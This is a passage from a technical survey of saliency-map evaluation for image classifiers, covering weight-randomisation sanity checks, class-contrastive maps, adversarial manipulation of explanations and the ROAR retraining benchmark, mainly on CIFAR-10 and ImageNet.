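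SmoothGrad is harder to classify. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts it as passing because randomisation changes its map a great deal, but the resulting map resembles the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the code for Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM had kept those maps identical in the original results, even when the early layers were random. In their own runs, the Guided Backpropagation map still did not change after they randomised the last layer of VGG-16. The method therefore fails at the layer that matters most for explaining a logit, but the claim that it ignores every layer was too strong.

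How much Grad-CAM's maps appear to change when the network is randomised depends on the measure. By SSIM, its ImageNet maps changed as little as those of the two guided methods. One possible reason is that SSIM equals 1 wherever both maps are blank, and Grad-CAM's final ReLU can leave large blank areas.

### Comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps of three ImageNet photographs with the output of an edge detector. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which had changed least in the weight test, resembled that output most. When they set everything in a photograph except its edges to zero and made the maps again, the two guided methods produced much the same maps as before. This suggests that these methods draw mainly on the photograph's edges.

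The resemblance alone would not prove much, since a faithful map would also look like an edge map if the network used edges. Randomising the weights distinguishes this case from one where the map marks edges regardless of what the network learned. If the network used the wing's edge to recognise airplanes, randomising the weights should change how strongly the map marks that edge.

Independent evidence also suggests that an outline can mislead. Sixt and colleagues cite an experiment by Geirhos and others in which ImageNet networks responded to texture more than shape, and classified a cat's silhouette filled with elephant skin as an elephant. A map that traced the silhouette would make it seem that the network had used the shape, which it had largely ignored.

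### Why the outline survives

Guided Backpropagation, as described earlier, approximately reproduces the photograph when the network's weights are random. Nie and colleagues explain why the upper layers have so little effect. The first layer reconstructs the image, and the layers above only determine the coefficient each filter gets. Those coefficients behave roughly like random numbers centred on zero whether the random network is deep or shallow.

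Training affects the map mainly through the first layer's filters. Trained filters match only some patches, and patches that match none of them don't appear in the map. A trained network's map can therefore leave out some of the background and look more selective, even though it barely depends on the class.

Max pooling does not change this behaviour, but it makes the deconvnet act much like Guided Backpropagation. In Nie and colleagues' simplest network, which has no pooling, the deconvnet produces noise.

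#### Backward rules that forget the class

A different cause affects methods that replace the derivative with a score called relevance. For example, LRP-α1β0, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts with the value of the chosen logit and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to their positive contributions, then repeats this down to the pixels. Each layer therefore multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries.

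Suppose every layer has two units and uses the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the airplane map start from the vector (1, 0) and the ship map from (0, 1):

| Layers passed | Airplane | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

The starting vectors have nothing in common, but after five layers they have become almost the same. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices generally behaves this way. It approaches a rank-one matrix, $C = c\gamma^T$, and multiplying any vector $v$ by such a matrix gives

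$$Cv = (\gamma^T v)\,c$$

The result always points along $c$, and $v$ affects only its size and sign. Software rescales a map before drawing it, so the chosen class can make almost no visible difference. The proof excludes some cases, such as matrices whose limit has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. Convolutional layers converge more slowly than fully connected ones, because each position exchanges relevance only with its neighbours.

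Sixt and colleagues tested for this convergence on CIFAR-10, using a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. For each of 200 images, they started the backward pass from random vectors instead of a logit and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction. For LRP-α1β0, the median was above 0.999999, so six layers were enough to remove almost all trace of the starting vector's direction.

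They calculated this separately at each position in the image, so the random start could still affect how strongly the method marked one position compared with another. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore a little weaker than a finding that all ten class maps look the same.

Sixt and colleagues measured complete maps on ImageNet for the larger networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The methods that converge produced nearly identical maps for the correct class and a random class, with an SSIM very close to 1. Other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The converging methods also had an SSIM close to 1 after weight randomisation that reached into the convolutional layers.

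DeepLIFT was the only modified backward method Sixt and colleagues tested that avoided the problem. It tracks positive and negative contributions and lets each influence the other. When they removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the others.

They suggest that few people noticed the problem because images in MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet usually contain one kind of object. If an airplane is the only object in an image, a map that outlines it looks right whichever logit the user selects. A photograph of a cat beside a dog would reveal the error, since the maps for "cat" and "dog" would each mark both animals.

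#### Multiplying by the photograph

The table with the four pixels shows the third cause. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both include a factor that copies the photograph's bright and dark areas into the map. Adebayo and colleagues showed this without a network by multiplying an image by random numbers. The image remained visible in the result, most clearly when many of its pixels were zero, as in MNIST.

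In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the similarity between maps from trained and randomised networks comes from multiplying by the input. They computed Integrated Gradients for an Inception network with and without this multiplication. Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was almost half as high. On MNIST networks trained with shuffled labels, the digit stayed visible with the multiplication and almost disappeared without it.

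For text, where each word is represented by many values instead of a single brightness, maps made with and without the input factor both changed when the network was randomised. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing the two. Without the factor, however, Integrated Gradients loses completeness and measures sensitivity instead of contributions.

#### Untrained filters and edges

Even the plain gradient can show edges in a random network. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with one filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. A version with a single row of pixels is enough to see the effect. Let the row be

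$$0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0.8,\ 0.8,\ 0.8$$

and let the filter multiply each pixel by 1 and its right-hand neighbour by −0.5, weights that could have come from a random draw.

In the dark area, the filter gives 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and in the bright area it gives 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Both are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. At the edge, the filter gives 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, which the ReLU replaces with zero. A pixel inside either flat area affects two active windows, so its gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The pixels next to the edge each affect only one active window, so the gradient is −0.5 on the dark side and 1 on the bright side.

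So the gradient is the same throughout both flat areas and differs only at the edge. The network has learned nothing, but its gradient map shows where the brightness changes. In deeper networks, other layers can blur this pattern or hide it in noise. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that a similar principle may apply to these networks.

### Can the choice of task cause a failure?

A trained network and a random one might also produce similar maps because both maps correctly show which pixels affect the output. In an MNIST image, everything except the digit is black, so a trained network uses the digit and a random network's output also depends mostly on it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this confounds the weight test, and that ImageNet's centred single objects may have a similar effect. CIFAR-10 photographs also show single, centred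 objects.

They propose to compare the maps over several tasks $t$ for which the same image could have served:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \left[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\right]\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M_t)$ is the map for a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ is the map for a random network. The original test looks only at the difference for the ordinary task. Yona and Greenfeld add tasks for which a correct map should look different from a random network's:

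- They delete the bottom half of some digits and train a network to tell complete digits from damaged ones.
- They add a rectangle or a circle to some digit images and train one network to recognise the added shape and another to recognise the digit.
- They place two photographs from TinyImageNet together, for example an espresso and a baboon. Only the photograph from one group of classes determines the label.

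In the second task, the maps marked the shape or the digit, depending on which the network had learned to recognise. The third task used an 18-layer ResNet that was pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted to the task, where it reached about 77% accuracy. In the espresso example, its Guided Backpropagation map marked only the espresso, while a random network's map marked both photographs. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed these tasks.

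The evidence is mainly example maps, but it refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on training. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise concludes that failing the test in one setting does not prove that a method is independent of the weights in general.

This helps less with an ordinary airplane photograph. If trained and random networks give the same outline for it, the outline is not evidence of what the trained network learned, whether the cause is the method or the task. A pair test would be easy to build from CIFAR-10, for instance by placing an airplane beside a frog and training a network to name only the vehicle. A method that marked both objects would be a poor choice for this dataset.

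### Noise and the order of the layers

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the weight-randomisation test to rank methods. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they compared it with an occlusion test, which replaces the 30 highest-scoring regions with blurred copies and measures how far the prediction falls. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly in the randomisation test but clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in the occlusion test.

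Part of this gap may come from the blurring, which removes fine detail such as edges and textures but keeps the colours. This gives an advantage to maps that mark such detail. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the pixels in other ways would give different results.

Their first explanation concerns the similarity measure. SSIM multiplies two terms, and the second is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

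where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so SSIM is close to zero as well. A procedure that ignored the network and printed new random numbers every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Raw gradients are noisy, and some of their apparent success may come from this.

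The second explanation is that the test randomises the layers from the top down, which at first leaves the lower layers untouched. If the untouched layers compute $\phi$ and the randomised layers above them compute $g$, the network's output is $g(\phi(x))$. When $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on that pixel for any $g$, so a faithful map must leave it dark both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised the upper part of VGG-16 and found that a lake surface and grass stayed unimportant in the LRP maps, while contours stayed visible.

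Strong responses also tend to stay influential after partial randomisation. Suppose $\phi$ responds at least ten times as strongly to the wing as to the sky, and has equally many units for each. By a theorem in the paper, the chance that random weights give the sky a larger positive total than the wing is at most about 3%. The wing would therefore probably stay bright in a faithful map of the partly randomised network.

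ResNets add another complication because their skip connections copy values past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a 34-layer ResNet, the new logits still correlated strongly with the old ones. The map hardly changed either, which was correct, because the network's behaviour had hardly changed. ResNets are common on CIFAR-10, so a researcher who runs the layer-by-layer version should check how much the logits moved before counting a stable map as a failure.

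These arguments mainly apply to partial randomisation, because a fully randomised network has no trained layers that could explain a surviving outline. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the model's parameters. They recommend using the test to check whether randomisation changes a method's maps at all, not to choose between two methods whose maps both change.

### What a pass proves

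*Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the weight test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. It is not sufficient, because a method can pass it and still produce wrong maps. If a programming error turned every gradient map upside down, the maps would mark the ground when the network had used the sky. They would still get the same rank correlations as the correct maps, because both would change by the same amount when the weights change.

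A fairly small modification can also make a method pass the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes the classes compete by using the gradients of all the logits instead of only the chosen one, which lets gradient times input and LRP pass. This usefully makes the maps depend more on the class, but passing alone does not show that the remaining pixels are the ones the network used.

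Developers nevertheless began to cite the weight-randomisation test in support of new methods. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that its learned masks became less similar to the originals as more layers were randomised, and counts this as a pass. It also reports a second test, which removes the marked pixels and retrains the classifier to check something the weight test does not, whether those pixels matter for classification.

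### Repaired tests and current use

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two replacements for the weight test, or model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). The same researchers first presented both replacements in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of comparing the two maps pixel by pixel.

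The idea behind the second version is that a trained network should produce a fairly orderly map and a random network a disorderly one. One way to express this is through entropy. If $q_k$ is the share of pixels whose scores fall into range $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

A map with most of its scores near zero has low entropy, and one with scores spread over many ranges has high entropy. An edge detector gives the same map for the trained and randomised networks, so its entropy does not rise. The entropy also does not rise for a procedure that outputs new random numbers each time, although a test using SSIM would give that procedure an almost perfect score. Randomising the whole network at once also avoids the dispute about the order in which to randomise the layers.

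The revised test, Efficient MPRT, could not detect the upside-down gradient map either, because that map has the same entropy as the correct one. The test also assumes that a good map of a trained network is simpler than a map of a randomised network, which may not be true for a classifier that uses small details all over the photograph.

Newer architectures are another reason to repeat the test instead of relying on the verdicts from 2018. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied it to three detectors trained on everyday photographs. They examined 15 detections and scored the maps by eye, with higher scores for greater sensitivity to the weights:

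| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation has nothing to modify and returns the ordinary gradient. With Faster R-CNN, randomisation produced a checkerboard pattern that kept SSIM high even though the pattern had moved across the image. The scores are subjective and the sample is small, but the contrast shows that conclusions about a method on one network may not hold for another.

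Researchers still used weight randomisation in 2026. The mammogram study *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* randomises the whole network at once, which avoids the problem of leaving the lower layers trained.

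## Identical predictions with different class maps

Two networks can give the same ten probabilities for every possible photograph and still have completely different class maps. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show this with a short argument. In the earlier softmax example, adding 5 to all ten logits left the probabilities unchanged. The same holds for any function $g(x)$ of the photograph, as long as every logit gets the same amount:

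$$\tilde z_c(x) = z_c(x) + g(x), \qquad \tilde p_c = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{z_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_c$$

The input gradients do change, because $\nabla \tilde z_c = \nabla z_c + \nabla g$. Every class map gains the same term, $\nabla g$, which has no effect on any prediction.

### One pixel and two logits

Suppose a photograph has a single pixel with value $x$, and a classifier has the logits $2x$ for airplane and $x$ for ship. The table shows what happens at $x = 1$ for three choices of $g$:

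| Added function | Airplane logit | Ship logit | Airplane probability | Airplane gradient | Ship gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0.731 | 2 | 1 |
| −2x | 0 | −1 | 0.731 | 0 | −1 |
| 10x | 12 | 11 | 0.731 | 12 | 11 |

The three classifiers make the same prediction at every value of $x$ because the airplane logit always exceeds the ship logit by $x$. But the pixel is missing from the second classifier's airplane map, and the third classifier's two class maps are nearly equal.

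For a full photograph, let $g(x) = K\sum_i t_i x_i$, where $t$ is a picture of a frog. The gradient of $g$ is $Kt$ for every photograph, so with a large enough $K$ all ten class maps show a frog. Averaging the maps of a class would not remove the frog. Other methods that explain a single logit have the same problem. For example, an occlusion score changes by the difference between $g$ for the whole photograph and $g$ for the covered one.

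Such a shift is possible in an ordinary network. In Captum's tutorial network, each logit is a weighted sum of 84 internal numbers plus a constant, so adding the same 84 numbers to each class's weights adds the same function to every logit. *How to Probe* (2025) makes this kind of change to a linear layer on top of a fixed network. The original and changed versions make identical predictions, but their LRP maps for the class "bighorn" are very different.

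Ordinary training limits this freedom. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the updates to the ten classes' weights in the last layer add up to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the average of those weights at its random starting value. Weight decay, which is commonly added to shrink all weights during training, pushes the average towards zero. An ordinary network is therefore unlikely to have a frog in all its maps, but we can't rule this out from its predictions alone.

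### What the gradients may describe instead

If the predictions do not determine the gradients, the recognisable structure in the gradient maps of ordinary networks needs explaining. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits contain an implicit model of what each class looks like. If $e^{z_c(x)}$ is proportional to how common the image $x$ is within class $c$, the gradient of $z_c$ shows how to make the image more typical of that class.

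They tested this on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using four versions of an 18-layer ResNet. One version had an extra training term, called score matching, that fits the implicit model to the data. Another had a term that makes the fit worse, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret then started from random images, changed them to raise a class logit, and checked how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class:

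| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Reversed score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Srinivas and Fleuret also replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients with the image's mean colour. The networks with score matching or a gradient penalty lost the least accuracy, but that could be because they tolerate altered images better. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore used all four networks' maps to choose pixels for the ordinary network. The maps from the score-matching and gradient-penalty networks were better than the ordinary network's own map at identifying pixels that network could do without. The same tests on CIFAR-10 showed similar trends.

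These results suggest that gradient maps partly reflect the data as well as how the network distinguishes classes. But the gradient penalty, which was not designed to model the data, worked better than score matching on the generated images, so smoother gradients may explain much of the improvement.

### Explaining a difference between classes

An obvious reply is to explain the difference between two logits, since both contain the same $g$:

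$$\nabla(\tilde z_a - \tilde z_s) = (\nabla z_a + \nabla g) - (\nabla z_s + \nabla g) = \nabla z_a - \nabla z_s$$

The logarithm of a class probability also works. Because the probabilities sum to one, $g$ cancels again:

$$\nabla \log \tilde p_c = \nabla z_c + \nabla g - \sum_k p_k(\nabla z_k + \nabla g) = \nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

For all three classifiers in the one-pixel example, the derivative of the logit difference is 1 and the derivative of the airplane class's log-probability is 0.269.

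This reply answers the objection about $g$, but two networks with almost identical probabilities can still have different maps. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapidly oscillating term, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to the loss, the negative log-probability. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and $m$ is 1,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by 1. They also point out that the gradient of the loss is close to zero for very confident predictions, so random effects of training can dominate the map.

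### Why different classes get similar maps

A shared $g$ is one reason why the ten class maps of a photograph can look alike. Another is that the classes share every layer except the last. If $h$ is the vector of numbers entering the last layer, $J$ its matrix of derivatives with respect to the pixels and $w_c$ the weights of class $c$, then

$$\nabla z_c = J^{T} w_c$$

Only $w_c$ differs between classes, so a pixel that barely affects $h$ is dark in every map.

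Two classes may also depend on the same pixels. Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), give the example of a bird photograph to which a network assigns probability 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for black-footed albatross, the correct class. Both Grad-CAM maps highlight the bird. Blurring the pixels with negative scores in the albatross map lowered the albatross probability to below 0.05, when it should have raised it. The remaining pixels supported albatross, but less strongly than they supported fulmar.

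Similar maps can therefore correctly describe two logits without explaining why the network preferred one class. But class maps can look alike even when the objects differ. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), the LRP maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each marked both animals in a photograph. *CASE* (2025) measures how many of the highest-scoring pixels two class maps of one image share. Most of the five Grad-CAM-type methods it tests fail to distinguish competing classes, even unrelated ones.

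### Making classes compete for pixels

Gupta and Arora, in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, noticed the same problem in an MNIST network. For an image of a 3, the digit was visible in the gradient-times-input maps of every class they show. Their solution is to compute the scores for all classes and keep a score only where the chosen class wins:

$$a_i^c = x_i\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \hat a_i^c = \begin{cases} a_i^c & \text{if } a_i^c > 0 \text{ and } a_i^c = \max_k a_i^k \\ a_i^c & \text{if } a_i^c < 0 \text{ and } a_i^c = \min_k a_i^k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

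If a pixel scores 0.3 for airplane and 0.5 for ship, it is left out of the airplane map. In a ReLU network without constant terms, the pixel scores for a class add up to its logit, so each score can be read as that pixel's contribution to the logit. The reasoning is that a pixel that contributes more to ship is poor evidence for airplane.

On ImageNet, randomising any layer of VGG-19 left these maps almost blank, unlike ordinary gradient-times-input maps. The number of classes probably contributed. If the scores were independent random numbers, the chosen class would have the highest or lowest score at about two in a thousand positions on ImageNet, but at about one in five on CIFAR-10. A randomised CIFAR-10 network could therefore leave much more of the airplane visible, but Gupta and Arora tested only ImageNet and MNIST.

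Competition also does not fully remove the effect of $g$. Adding $g$ changes a pixel's score by the same amount for every class, which preserves the order of the classes but can change the signs and sizes of their scores. In the one-pixel example, the airplane class wins the pixel with a score of 2. Adding $10x$ raises that score to 12. Adding $-3x$ instead lowers it to −1, which is negative but not the lowest, so the pixel disappears from the airplane map.

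### Class-contrastive maps

Wang and Wang subtract the other classes' maps instead. If $\phi^c$ is the map for class $c$, their weighted contrast is

$$\phi^c_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^c - \sum_{s \neq c}\alpha_s\phi^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{k\neq c}e^{z_k}}$$

The weights $\alpha_s$ add up to one, so any shared $g$ cancels. Likely alternatives get the most weight, so the frog map hardly matters if the classifier gives frog a probability near zero. For gradients, the result is the gradient of the softmax probability, given earlier, divided by $p_c(1-p_c)$. Computing it therefore takes only one backward pass, starting from the probability instead of the logit. The same holds for Grad-CAM without its final ReLU. Gupta and Arora had tried gradients of the softmax outputs and reported that they did not work well.

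Wang and Wang compare their method with two simpler ones. Mean contrast subtracts the average map of the other classes. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the result looked almost the same as the original map. A network whose last-layer weights average to zero across classes would give this result, because subtracting the other classes' average would then only multiply the map by 200/199. Max contrast subtracts the map of the strongest competing class, so the maps of the top two classes are exact opposites and leave out the third class.

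To test the maps, Wang and Wang kept only the pixels with positive scores and blurred the rest. They used photographs in which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1, and measured that class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. A good map for the second class should raise its share:

| Dataset | Original photograph | Grad-CAM | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
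| Birds | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 |
| Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 |

In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the bird experiment and got similar numbers (0.461 for Grad-CAM and 0.759 for weighted contrast). They corrected an equation and a misreported setting in the original paper. They also objected that the result is unsurprising, because the test measures probabilities, which only one of the two methods explains.

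The benefit nearly disappeared when one class dominated. For photographs whose second most likely class had a probability below 0.1, keeping the positive pixels left the top class's share at 0.981 with Grad-CAM and 0.979 with weighted contrast. Most CIFAR-10 predictions are probably this confident. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that comparing the correct class with the predicted one is still useful when the network is wrong.

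Neither study used CIFAR-10. The question itself is older, and *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) phrases it as "Why P, rather than Q?" Recent methods differ in what they compare:

- *CASE* subtracts the gradient components that a class shares with the classes a network often confuses it with. Its maps are more class-specific than those of the methods it tests against, and about as faithful in most settings.
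- *DiffCAM* (2025) compares a photograph with a group of reference images, such as all the images of one other class.
- *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) applies the idea to HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, and shows that networks that differ only by a shared shift then get the same maps.

Another approach is to change the training. *How to Probe* trains the last layer with binary cross-entropy, which turns each logit into a separate yes-or-no probability. Adding $g$ would then change the predictions. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) keeps the softmax layer for the prediction and uses a second branch with separate probabilities to make the map.

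### Small changes to the photograph

The map can also change while the network stays the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for a change $\delta$ to the photograph that alters the map as much as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\bigl(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\bigr) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and the same predicted class}$$

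Here $I$ is the map, $D$ measures how different two maps are, and $\epsilon$ limits how much any colour value may change. One version of the attack lowers the scores of the highest-scoring pixels, another moves the map's centre of mass, and a third shifts importance to a chosen region. In an ImageNet photograph of a truck, the third version moved the map's bright area to a cloud, and the network still classified the image as "trailer truck".

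Even random changes to ImageNet images greatly altered their importance maps. When Ghorbani and colleagues moved every pixel value up or down by 8 on the 0–255 scale, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

On CIFAR-10, Ghorbani and colleagues used a network with 73% accuracy. The attacks again changed the maps more than random noise did, and Integrated Gradients was more stable than the plain gradient or DeepLIFT. The maps were less fragile than those for ImageNet, which they attribute to CIFAR-10's smaller number of inputs. Many tiny changes can add up if they all shift the same internal value in the same direction. If the weights are equal in size and the overall change to the image has a fixed length, the combined shift grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it is about seven times larger for a 224-by-224 photograph than for a CIFAR-10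 image.

Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient maps are correct. Each map shows the network's sensitivity at its own image, and that sensitivity differs between two images that look the same to a person.

#### Curvature

How much the gradient changes depends on the second derivatives of the logit, which form a matrix called the Hessian, $H$:

$$\nabla z_c(x+\delta) - \nabla z_c(x) \approx H\delta$$

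Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, describe this geometrically. Images that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker can move along the surface without changing the output, and the gradient turns quickly where the surface bends sharply. For example, moving 0.1 along a circle of radius 0.1 turns the perpendicular by about 57 degrees.

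The attack can make an image's map match any target, such as another photograph's map. On ImageNet it worked for six attribution methods, and the predicted class never changed. The paper also reports success on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 network of about 92% accuracy, but only for LRP and with two example images.

ReLU networks have sharp kinks where a unit switches on or off. Dombrowski and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation, softplus, when they compute the map:

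$$\text{softplus}_\beta(t) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta t})$$

The largest possible change in the gradient's direction is provably proportional to $\beta$ and to the distance moved along the surface. A $\beta$ of around 1 largely restored the original maps of manipulated images and made new attacks harder. For a network with one layer, this smoothing is nearly equivalent to SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies. However, the smoothed map describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction.

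A later study avoids this by changing the network itself. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with weight decay, softplus and a penalty on the Hessian. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range to all 10,000 test images and measured the correlation between the maps before and after:

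| Method | Ordinary network | Network with all three changes |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The improvement is large, but the test used random noise rather than a deliberate attack. Very strong weight decay or Hessian penalties also lowered accuracy. Stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, since the two most stable methods in the table can produce nearly the same map for every class.

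Reducing curvature does not solve the problem of the shared function either. The frog function is linear, so adding it leaves the Hessian unchanged. Adding the function would even make the maps look more stable, because the same frog would dominate them before and after any change to the photograph. Testing the stability of log-probability maps avoids this problem, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) uses these maps to study how training affects curvature. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), which combines adversarial training with feature-map smoothing, still explains the predicted class's logit.

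## Deleting the important pixels and retraining

A map that passes the randomisation test may still mark pixels the network doesn't need. Deletion scores test this more directly. A researcher ranks each image's pixels by map score, replaces the top 10% (102 pixels on CIFAR-10) with a fixed colour, runs the network again, and repeats this with larger percentages. If the maps are faithful, accuracy should fall quickly.

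As with occlusion, the unfamiliar fill can also lower accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of pixels still held most of the useful information, so the drop came mainly from the unfamiliarity of the altered images.

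### ROAR

Hooker and colleagues therefore made retraining part of the test, which they called ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in each image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five networks each time.

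Lower accuracy after retraining means a better map. For comparison, the researchers also deleted pixels at random and in the order given by an edge detector, neither of which uses the network.

Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset to show why retraining helps. Only four of its 16 inputs carry information about the label. They tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 useless inputs first for deletion. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

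The main experiments used ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds), not CIFAR-10. These are some of the ImageNet results with 90% of the pixels deleted:

| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Input gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to the gradient | 11.09% |
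| VarGrad, applied to the gradient | 10.41% |

Deleting the pixels that the gradient, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation ranked highest reduced the retrained model's accuracy less than deleting random pixels. Results were similar on the other datasets, although Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than the random ranking on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were deleted. The poor results were partly due to ranking pixels with large negative scores last. Squaring the scores before ranking made all three methods slightly better than random.

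SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the noisy copies' scores, as Captum's tutorial does, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores. For a pixel with scores $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and mean $\bar g$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j^2 = \mathrm{Var}(g) + \bar g^2$$

so the two methods nearly agree when the mean is small. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to delete whole objects, while the other methods deleted scattered pixels, but they could not say why this worked so well.

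ROAR is also limited because it measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may include evidence the original network ignored. Suppose the original recognises an airplane by its left wing. A faithful map marks that wing, but after it is deleted the new network can learn to use the right wing, so accuracy barely falls. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant evidence can make a good ranking look bad in this way. They expect accuracy to drop sharply once all the redundant evidence is gone, which is one reason for testing the deletion of several different shares of the pixels.

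### ROAR on CIFAR-10

Because retraining takes a lot of compute, researchers soon turned to CIFAR-10. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five deletion levels, with three networks for each combination, 120 in total. It did not run this test on ImageNet. Grad-CAM did well and Integrated Gradients did poorly.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that deleting pixels selected using Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 until 70% of all pixels were gone. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA. The paper suggests that smooth maps may have an advantage, and smoothing the InputIBA maps did bring their results close to Grad-CAM's.

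### How a deleted shape can reveal the class

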